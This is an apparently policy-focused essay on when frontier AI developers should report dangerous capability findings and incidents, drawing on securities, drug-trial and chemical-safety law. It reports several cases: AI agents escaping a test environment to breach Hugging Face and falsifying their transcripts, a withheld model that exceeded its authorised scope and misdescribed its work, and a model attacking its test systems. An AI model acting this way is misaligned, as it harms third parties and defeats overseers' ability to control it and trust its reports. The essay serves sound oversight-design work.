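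The gap is reasonable because a company may not know on the first day whether thieves took a million customer records or something trivial. If details are missing, the rule lets the company disclose first and amend later. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), the amendment is due within four business days after the missing information becomes available, and companies increasingly use a different part of the form for incidents that aren't material. An AI developer could likewise send a short notice marked as unconfirmed, instead of choosing between silence and a full report.

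The idea of materiality transfers worst because it depends on whether investors would care, and investors might welcome the news that a model can hack better than anyone else. The rule also covers only public companies and only incidents, so it doesn't cover a dangerous ability that nobody has used. Because the SEC report is public, the rule needs a narrow exception, which Cooley describes, for disclosures that would seriously threaten national security or public safety. For frontier models, that exception might apply to a large share of the important findings.

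### The Daimler case and intermediate steps

Whether a company must report each step towards an outcome or only the outcome has been a question in European securities law for years, and it also arises during AI training. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns them. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably move the price of a company's shares.

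The leading case, *Geltl v Daimler*, concerned the early departure of the carmaker's chief executive in 2005. Daimler's supervisory board, which appoints and removes top managers, approved the departure on 28 July. Corporate Law and Governance (2012) recounts that a former shareholder sought compensation, alleging that Daimler had disclosed the news too late. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether precise information could exist before the board's decision. The Court of Justice held in June 2012 that it could. The intermediate steps in a "protracted process", meaning one that unfolds over time, can be precise information too.

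The court had little choice, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2019), because the same definition also determined when insiders may trade. If the steps before 28 July hadn't counted, people who knew about them could have traded shares freely.

Fieldfisher's *Inside information* describes the German court's second question, which was how likely a future event must be to count as inside information. One option was a sliding scale, under which a less likely event would count if its effect on the share price would be very large. The Court of Justice rejected this and required a realistic prospect in every case. For dangerous AI models, a sliding scale seems better. A 10% chance that a model can help someone make a pandemic virus should be reported sooner than a 10% chance that it can write convincing spam. The EPA's approach, which considers both seriousness and likelihood, fits this better than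 the Daimler test.

After the case, companies had to publish intermediate steps or justify a delay. CMS says they could delay if disclosure would harm their legitimate interests, silence wasn't likely to mislead the public, and they could keep the information confidential. Annunziata's *Protracted Processes and the Timing of Disclosure After the Listing Act* (2026) explains that companies responded by systematically delaying disclosure. Volkswagen even argued in court that it had lawfully delayed disclosure while it concealed its manipulation of diesel engines.

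#### The reform of June 2026

From 5 June 2026, the EU no longer requires a company to publish the intermediate steps of a protracted process, only the final event. The company must keep the steps confidential, and Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms* (2026) notes that the company has to disclose if it can no longer do so. The ban on insider trading still applies from the first step that counts as inside information.

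The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) supports the reform with a list of 35 final events, which took effect on 19 July. Under its *Annexes* (European Commission, 2026), a company must disclose the removal of a top manager once its governing body has decided on it. If the Daimler case happened now and nothing leaked, the company could wait for the board's decision on 28 July. For drug trials, the final event is the end of the trial, so investors may wait months for news that the FDA, where its rules apply, must receive within days.

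Companies can still influence the date by postponing the formal decision. The Commission asks supervisory boards to decide as soon as possible after management boards do, and a company must be able to explain its choice of final event if the regulator asks. For events not on the list, the company has to work out the right moment by comparing them with events that are.

Copying the final-event rule for frontier models without changing it would be a mistake. Training and releasing a model is clearly a protracted process, so a developer might say that the final event is the decision to release, and keep every alarming result to itself until then. But the Commission defines a protracted process as one that aims at "an intended objective or result", and a dangerous ability is often unintended. Discovering one is more like what prompts a profit warning, when a company finds that its results will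 be much worse than it had forecast. Annunziata explains that the new regime treats such surprises as one-off events that require immediate disclosure.

Even then, the duty to disclose may not start immediately. Annunziata cites a case about the Italian engineering company Saipem, in which a Milan court accepted that a company may need time to check the figures before a profit warning is precise enough to publish. AI developers would also need time to check surprising results, and could misuse that time, as companies could.

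The reform's other change is more useful for AI. A company can no longer delay disclosing information that contrasts with its latest public statement on the subject. That statement can be an interview, a social media post or an advertisement. The Commission's examples of contrasting information include missed deadlines for a product under development. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that had told the public its models can't give serious help to attackers would have to correct this immediately if it found that one can. Such a rule is easy to apply because the regulator can compare the finding with the company's statement, but it gives companies a reason to say less.

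### Whose knowledge counts?

The European rules still don't settle when a company knows something. If a tester discovers a dangerous ability and tells the head of safety three days later, and the board hears about it three weeks after the discovery, the company could have known on day 0, day 3 or day 21, depending on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

In the litigation over Volkswagen's diesel engines, a court in Braunschweig said that compensation depends on whether any member of the executive board knew that the plan was cheating, according to *German court says VW should have made public its plans for emissions-cheating*. Volkswagen said the board had no reliable knowledge of the illegal software until years after engineers began using it. But according to SKW Schwarz, a law firm, a preliminary court assessment in the case extended responsibility to senior executives below the board,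 such as those in engine development. On that view, it doesn't matter much when someone officially told the board.

The law firm thinks Article 17 might also cover knowledge that a company could have obtained. Under the three possible standards, a company could be held to know what its board actually knew, what its senior staff knew, or what it would have known if it had organised itself properly.

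Corporate groups raise the question of whose knowledge counts. In January 2026, Germany's top civil court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice about a claim against Porsche Holding, Volkswagen's parent company. Burger's *German court seeks guidance from EU court on Porsche Holding investor case* reports that one question is whether investors must show that the holding company had prior knowledge of Volkswagen's conduct. Deminor's *Porsche Securities Litigation* describes another, which is whether knowledge that the law only attributes to a subsidiary can also be attributed to its parent. The German court is inclined to say no, because a parent can't be expected to build controls inside a separate company. An AI laboratory can also belong to a larger group, so a duty placed only on the parent could fail if the law doesn't treat the parent as knowing what its subsidiary knows. The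 duty should apply to whichever company develops or runs the model.

Starting the duty only when the board actually knows is fairest to directors, who can't report what nobody told them, but it rewards a company for keeping its board ignorant. Treating what staff know as known to the company removes that reward, though careful companies could respond by telling researchers to put less in writing. The second rule seems better for AI, because researchers are usually the first to see a dangerous result, and the company decides how quickly their warnings reach the board. It would work best if staff had to report such results to a named person and were protected when they did.

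Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which raises a question that none of these laws had to answer. If a monitor flags a dangerous action and no human reads the alert for a month, it is unclear whether the company knew about the action during that month. Under the wording of section 8(e), there is a decent case that the company has obtained the information. Under the SEC's rule, the reporting deadline has not started, because nobody has made the determination that triggers it. An AI law should probably treat an alert as known once a reasonable company would have read it, perhaps within a few days for the most serious category.

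### Choosing a standard and a clock

| Duty | Whose knowledge | What starts the duty | Clock | How a company can delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 151(c) | The inventor's | Discovering, or having reason to believe, that the invention is useful | 180 days | Dispute when its use became apparent |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | The maker's, processor's or distributor's | Information that reasonably supports a finding of substantial risk | "Immediately" | Call the evidence inconclusive |
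| Drug trials, most serious risks | The sponsor's; the investigator can also judge seriousness | Determining that the information qualifies | 15 days | Take longer over the determination |
| Drug trials, unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions | The same | Receiving the information | 7 days | Dispute that the drug may be the cause |
| SEC cyber rule | The company's own judgement | Determining that the incident is material | 4 business days | Take longer over the determination |
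| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Unsettled | The final event, or precise information if there is no protracted process | As soon as possible | Postpone the formal decision |

An AI law could avoid the SEC's open-ended wait by keeping a short deadline after the company's determination and adding a maximum that runs from the first credible evidence. Suppose the company had 3 days from its determination and at most 10 days from the evidence. If it saw the evidence on day 1 and confirmed it on day 2, it would have to report by day 5. If it took until day 21 to confirm, it would still have to report by day 11 and mark the finding as unconfirmed.

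A maximum of this kind would produce some false alarms. The FDA's experience with uninformative reports suggests that the law should require evidence of a specified danger, so that a single odd transcript doesn't trigger a report. The risk of reporting early also depends on who reads the report. The EU stopped requiring companies to publish intermediate steps partly because immature information can mislead investors, who may trade on it the same day. This reason for waiting is much weaker when a regulator receives an unconfirmed finding in confidence, because the regulator can ask for another test.

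The EU reform also requires insiders to stop trading as soon as inside information exists, even when the company can wait months to publish it. Similarly, an AI developer could have to tighten access to a model at the first credible sign of danger, before anyone has decided what the report should contain. The developer should record the date and the evidence when it does this, so that a regulator can check whether it reported on time without relying on what its staff remember.

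## When a capability finding should be reported

A law that starts the reporting period at the first credible evidence of danger must still define what that evidence has to show. Tests of a frontier model produce many ambiguous results, and a company's staff may argue for weeks about what they mean.

### From an odd transcript to a decision

Suppose a tester reads a transcript in which a model breaks into a practice server by a route nobody expected. The model may have been lucky, or it may have seen the answer during training. The tester runs a full set of hacking tests, and the model scores far above the company's forecast. Specialists study the scores and can no longer rule out that the model has reached a level of ability the company treats as dangerous. Three weeks of further tests show that it has. A committee of senior staff then meets and records its decision.

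A single odd transcript is usually too weak to report, because a company that runs a model millions of times will see many of them. Each still deserves a second look, and perhaps tighter access in the meantime. OpenAI already handles its most serious monitoring alerts this way, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. A surprisingly high score is stronger evidence, but it matters only if it is near a dangerous level. The committee's decision comes too late, because the company chooses when the committee meets.

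The two remaining options are to start the duty to report on the day the company can no longer rule out that the model has reached the dangerous level, or on the day it confirms this.

"Cannot rule out" needs a definition, because no finite number of tests can rule out an ability completely. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. (Both figures assume independent tasks of equal difficulty.) A rule should state the success rate that must be ruled out, or a company could claim to have ruled out an ability after 20 failed attempts.

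### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 1 September

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks. A model is Critical if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

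OpenAI had run the tests "over the past few days" and reached its conclusion "last night", which would be 6 August, but its 18 August post dates the determination to 7 August. The one-day difference hardly matters, but it shows that a company can give two dates for the same decision even when describing it openly.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day vulnerabilities in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating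 system from an ordinary user account.

These checks were worth the time because a perfect score based on memorised answers would have been a false alarm. But how long a company can wait depends on the wording of the law. The table assumes a 7-day deadline. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first release, to a limited set of organisations, was on 3 September.

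| What starts the clock | Date | Report due | Compared with first release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to believe that Astra may be Critical | 6 August at the latest | 13 August | 21 days before |
| OpenAI determined that Astra may be Critical | 7 August, in its later account | 14 August | 20 days before |
| OpenAI determined that Astra is Critical | 1 September at the latest | 8 September | 5 days after |
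| OpenAI confirmed that Astra is Critical | 1 September, if its own evidence is enough | 8 September | 5 days after |

"Determined" is the most troublesome word because it could apply to either date. A regulator could point out that OpenAI used the word for the August conclusion. The company could reply that it had determined only that Astra might be Critical.

"Confirmed" also leaves room for delay, though it sounds firmer. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it "now" believed Astra met the threshold, and the expert-led examples it published involved one browser and one operating system. The threshold requires "many" systems without specifying how many, so a company that wanted to delay could have kept testing more systems before confirming the finding.

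OpenAI told the public about a day after reaching its August conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. But under a rule that required reporting only after confirmation, a more secretive company could have said nothing in August, released the model on 3 September and reported the finding five days later.

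A company should send a short notice when it can't rule out a dangerous capability level, and a full report once it has a firm answer. In Astra's case, the notice would have reached officials while they could still influence what OpenAI did. During those 25 days, OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. A regulator would want to check steps like these while the company is taking them.

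### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that calls for safeguards or a report once a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve companies' policies published by December 2025. The thresholds most commonly covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

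OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases existing risks, and the company must have safeguards before deploying it. A model is Critical if it could cause a kind of severe harm with no ready precedent, and the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Companies define capability levels such as "High" and "Critical" differently. In the versions that METR compared, a model that enables people with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon is High at OpenAI. The same model could be Critical at Microsoft, whose Critical level includes significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person. If a law required a report whenever a model reached its developer's own "Critical" level, Microsoft might have to report an ability that OpenAI would not. Such a law would also give companies a reason to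 raise their thresholds. The law should instead define the abilities that must be reported, or have a regulator define them.

Thresholds also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. By August, officials would have learned almost nothing from a report that Astra was at least High. In November, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), two new OpenAI models were Critical for cybersecurity. The new finding was that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

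The EU's Code of Practice offers a partial remedy by requiring its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If every report had to name the next level and estimate how far the model was from it, officials would still learn something from a report on a model that was already Critical.

### Reporting before it is time to stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls for a government-led project to keep a "significant buffer" between the capability level that staff must report and the level at which work must stop. The reporting levels should be set very cautiously while the science of testing is immature.

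How big should the buffer be? It has to cover whatever progress the model makes before anyone can act:

reporting level = stopping level − daily progress × (days between tests + days allowed for the report + days the regulator needs)

Suppose work must stop when a model succeeds in 60% of a set of attacks, and its score rises by half a percentage point a day during training. If the company tests every 14 days and has 7 days to report, and the regulator needs 14 days to respond, the reporting threshold needs a buffer of 0.5 × 35, or 17.5 points. The company should therefore report when the score reaches 42.5%. If progress were twice as fast, it should report at 25%.

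"Cannot rule out Critical" already works somewhat like a reporting level just below the one at which OpenAI requires the strictest safeguards. By contrast, a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers appears to have no buffer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says outside evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could seek a court order to stop a model only if it posed such a risk, so officials might already have grounds to go to court when they received the report.

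#### Precursor abilities

The formula assumes steady progress, but dangerous abilities can appear suddenly. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) therefore proposes tracking "but for" skills, the smaller skills without which a model could not do something dangerous. It would group them into zones ranging from basic skills to unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about such a skill as soon as they identified it, before deployment. The institutes would warn each other and protect the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the unacceptable zone.

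Testing each step of an attack separately could give a company earlier warning than testing only the whole attack. Suppose an attack has four steps, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it, gaining wider access and avoiding detection. If a model succeeds at each step half the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack in about 6% of attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 80%, it completes about 41%. A company that tested only the whole attack would see the rate rise from 6% to 41%, while one that tested each step would already have seen that the model could do all four fairly often.

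Many precursors are ordinary skills, which weakens the proposal. Customers pay for help finding flaws in code, for example, and every frontier model can now do this to some degree. A model might also reach the same result in a way the list doesn't cover. Precursors seem most useful as entries in a periodic report, with a separate notice only when a model gains the last skill it needs for a dangerous action.

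### From the 2024 proposals to current bills

The idea of reporting dangerous abilities to a government predates most of the laws in force. In April 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* noted that a public database of more than 2,000 AI incidents covered only harms from systems already in use. It proposed that developers also report near misses and evidence of abilities such as deception, cyberattacks or weapons development. The reports would go to government, independent experts and other developers, but only developers that contributed information would receive it. The approach resembles coordinated disclosure in software security, where the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it.

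Little of this became law. Executive Order 14110 required companies to share red-team results, but only until January 2025. SB 53 and the state laws that followed it don't require a separate report when a company discovers a dangerous capability.

The closest proposal in Congress is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless it passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to report to the Commerce Department within 7 days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Reportable activity includes abilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or with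 weapons of mass destruction, even if nobody has used those abilities.

Under the bill, each report would give the date or approximate period when the developer discovered the information, and the developer would send updates as it learned more. Officials couldn't use a report to take enforcement action against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. These are good features, but the wording has two problems. The bill should refer to the day when a test first shows an ability, because an ability doesn't "occur" on a particular day. And "reasonably believes" could require someone at the company to actually hold the belief, while "has reason to believe" would not.

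The bill gives Commerce 180 days to decide which models it covers, but the decision could take much longer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after passing a law to collect reports of them.

The bill also drops the 2024 idea of telling other developers about capability findings. The Commerce Department could share reports only within the government. Competing companies often develop similar capabilities within months of each other, so officials should at least be able to tell other developers which tests to run.

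### GPT-6.1 Astra, a withheld model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model planned for ChatGPT and Codex. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than the previous version and didn't accurately disclose its actions in some tests.

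A disclosure duty that starts at release would never have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI didn't release it. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, but a release report on that model wouldn't have to cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

A duty to report abilities might also have missed the published problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was its tendency to exceed its instructions or misdescribe its work. A model doesn't need to be especially capable to do either. A rule on findings should therefore cover dangerous tendencies as well as abilities.

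| Rule | Status in September 2026 | Would it reach GPT-6.1 Astra? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 transparency report | In force | No, because OpenAI never deployed the model |
| SB 53 summary of internal-use risks | In force | Yes, if OpenAI had assessed catastrophic risks from using it internally |
| SB 53 incident report | In force | Probably not for behaviour seen only in tests |
| EU Model Report | Applies to signatories of the Code | Probably not as a new model, because it never reached the market |
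| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Probably, if the behaviour amounted to deception or evading control |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Perhaps, if an outside auditor had found a hazard |

California's confidential summary is the best reporting route among the rules in force, but it depends on staff having used the model for real work, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they did. Outsiders can't check whether the state received anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

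The Great American AI Act has a narrow list of reportable incidents. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* lists unauthorised access to or theft of a model's weights, failure of safeguards, and loss of control. A bad test result alone isn't on the list. But the draft would bring in licensed auditors, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says a developer would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found.

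Moran's bill comes closest to covering a model like this, but it excludes behaviour that appeared only in a test designed to elicit it, provided that the model wasn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. GPT-6.1 Astra probably meets the production-use condition, and the design of the tests isn't public. OpenAI would have had most trouble with the last condition, because it withheld the model for not being good enough for users and so could hardly argue that users would never have seen the behaviour. It could still argue that an inaccurate summary of completed work was a mistake, not an attempt to deceive.

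When a company withholds a flawed model, the weights still exist, staff may keep using them, and the next version may have the same fault. Regulators want companies to withhold such models, and requiring a report might discourage them, but a single page would take little work. It would explain what the tests found, who still has access and how the company will test the successor. With that page, an official could have asked before 17 November what had changed in GPT-6.2 Astra.

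GPT-6.1 Astra isn't the only such model. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company hasn't publicly named and has since deactivated, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. The public knows about that model because of the attack. If testers had found the same abilities and OpenAI had switched the model off, no release-based rule would have required the company to disclose anything.

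### The incentive not to test

Nobody can easily measure how much a duty to report findings discourages testing. The effect is probably smaller for a company that sells its models for cyber defence than for one with no commercial use for the results, because the first company needs to know how good its models are.

One response is to require tests on a schedule, whatever the company expects to find. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff report every quarter, whenever a model shows a listed ability, and each time "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. The paper cites company policies that set this factor at 2 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 6 for Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew tenfold during a project, a factor of 2 would require three rounds of tests, while a factor of 4 or 6 would require only one.

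Tests can also be a condition for moving a model to the next stage. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. If the law required dangerous-capability tests at the same point, a company could avoid them only by giving up internal use of its model.

A "cannot rule out" trigger also gives companies a reason to test their models. A company that hasn't tested a model can't rule out that it is dangerous, so it would have to report it, but testing could remove that duty. The drawback is that nearly every new frontier model would start out reportable. This is acceptable if the first notice is a few lines long and the company can withdraw it once test results rule out the danger.

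Someone must still check that the tests are rigorous. A company could run a required test with too few attempts or without the tools that real attackers would use. Independent evaluators, as in Anthropic's draft bill, reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the companies they evaluate could be paying them, though the draft would forbid tying the payment to the result.

### Weak tests, late discoveries and too many reports

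Even honest tests can understate what a model can do. METR found that only seven of the twelve policies commit to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing. The test setup can also change the result greatly. OpenAI published Astra's cyber scores for the version with special access for defenders. A test of the version ordinary users get might have shown mainly how often it refused. Apollo warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour weaker evidence. A report should therefore state the tools, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. A lower reporting level also leaves some room for error.

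Someone may also discover a capability long after release, for instance by giving an old model new tools. A knowledge trigger has an advantage over a release trigger here because it can apply at any time. Suppose a company releases a model in January, and a new test in October shows that it can plan a serious attack. Under a 7-day rule, the report is due in October. If outside researchers make the discovery, the clock should start when the company receives their evidence.

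New tests can also reveal dangerous behavior in older models. While preparing Astra, OpenAI built a trap based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. Astra never did, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards. OpenAI presented this as evidence of progress, but it was also new evidence about an existing model. A good rule would require companies to run each new danger test on the older models they still offer.

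The drawback is the number of reports. If 15 companies each sent one notice a week, officials would read 780 a year. If 10 of those, or one in 78, described serious dangers, tired readers might miss some. Moran's bill would require Commerce to minimise ambiguity and duplication, but it doesn't specify how.

A regulator could require a notice only when a model exceeds the highest level the company has already reported in that field. If 15 companies each reached a new level in each of three fields every four months, they would send 135 notices a year. An official could read each one properly and have time to ask for another test. The regulator would need to define the levels, because a company that defined its own could make them so wide that it rarely reached a new one. Findings that don't reach a new level could go in the quarterly report, where officials could check whether several companies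 had seen the same small change.

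## When an incident starts the clock

An incident is easier to recognise than a dangerous ability because something has already happened, and lawmakers have been much more willing to require reports of incidents. By July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its law that September, and New York and Illinois have since followed.

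In the incidents that most worried officials in 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems but didn't physically hurt anyone. Most of these laws cover such incidents poorly or not at all.

### Definitions and deadlines

The three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
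- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception can count before anyone has suffered harm. New York adds that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

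Under the EU's AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rule | Words that start the clock | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
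| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days | Yes, except for deception |
| RAISE Act (New York) | "a determination", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | As in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | As in California |
| Emergency rule in all three states | The developer "discovers" that a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury | 24 hours | As in California |
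| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No separate starting words | "without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" | 2 to 15 days | Yes, except for a serious cybersecurity breach |

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) uses "discovering", the vaguest of these terms. It could mean noticing the event or establishing that it meets the legal definition. Suppose alerts on 1 March give a company reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and a committee confirms it on 22 March. California's deadline is 16 March on the first reading and 6 April on the second.

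New York nearly had the same problem. The governor's memo on signing the RAISE Act described a 72-hour deadline that ran only from a "determination", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the example, the report would have been due on 25 March. The final text in the New York State Senate's copy adds reasonable belief as a starting point, which moves the deadline forward to 4 March. But it joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't say which one controls. A company could claim that it may choose, though this would make the addition pointless. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the argument by using reasonable belief alone.

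The 24-hour emergency rule has a more serious defect, because it applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights, and the developer learns that they plan to use them in an attack tomorrow. Nobody has died or been injured, so the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident and the rule doesn't apply. The rule might help protect later victims, but it doesn't protect the first ones unless the model also deceived its developer.

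#### The graded deadlines in Europe

The EU's Code sets shorter deadlines for more urgent incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, an online guide, gives the same 10-day limit for a death under the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. Those rules are in a different article, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on them doesn't cover frontier models.

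A company gets less time to report a cyberattack than to report a death. The attack can still be spreading when the company finds out about it, and a quick warning can help other possible victims.

The clock starts when the company learns that its own model was involved. This protects a developer that has read about a hack in the news and has no reason to think its model was involved. It also means the victim can know about an attack for weeks before any AI company has to report it.

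The Code is better than the state laws at getting information after the first report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Under the state laws, a developer "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. Without compulsory updates, officials might get nothing more than a vague first report.

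Penalties under the state laws are small relative to a large developer's revenue. CNA reports fines of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same structure in Illinois. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's reporting duty also covers smaller frontier developers, but the fines in its section on violations apply only to large ones.

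### Why the EU definition may miss Hugging Face

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, though it may not have been required to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) begins by explaining that the Act originally regulated AI systems with particular purposes. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT, but they didn't write a new definition of a serious incident for them.

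Of the four outcomes in that definition, only serious harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year. Nobody died, EU law doesn't treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and nothing public suggests a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack didn't damage any. On a literal reading, then, the company had no duty to report the breach.

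California's definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen data or damaged software could count. But this makes little difference because the relevant harm has to come from a risk measured at more than $1 billion.

The Commission's addition of serious cybersecurity breaches only partly fills the gap. Its guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could cover only attacks on the model. The Institute argues that the phrase also covers attacks by a model, because one example in the guidelines is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out. The Code also lists cyberattacks among the systemic risks that developers must address.

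The self-exfiltration argument seems a little weak, since a model that copies itself out is still breaching its own developer's security. A simpler argument may be that OpenAI's agents had to break out of the company's test environment to reach Hugging Face, and that this escape was a breach related to the model whether or not the later attack counts. OpenAI could still dispute whether the escape alone was "serious". The Institute cites the circumvented controls, the roughly 1,200 agents involved, and the agents that falsified their own transcripts as signs that the incident was serious.

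Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, so a company willing to litigate could rely on the narrower definition in the Act.

#### Models that never reach the market

A second difficulty is that the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the model that played the main part in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the wider incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The Institute thinks Sol is the more natural basis for a report. Once Sol brought the incident within the Act, the report would also have to include the internal model, because a report without the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires.

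So the duty to report may have depended on a product launch. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the internal model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but the AI Office might have had no right to a report.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have reported every incident. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute says that OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, and suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. It wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by models count as incidents, and to include near misses that show a material increase in risk. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It is unclear whether companies have to report near misses.

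The Institute would also reward companies for reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could go further by promising to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Aviation regulators give similar protection to people who report safety problems.

### Three incidents in 2026

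At least three dates matter in each incident: when it happened, when the company realised its model was responsible, and when the company or someone else told the people who needed to know.

| Case | Event | Company aware | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI's public statement, by the end of July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The Australian government heard on 10 September |
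| US visa applications | Between May and August | Unclear | October |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to connect it with its own test.

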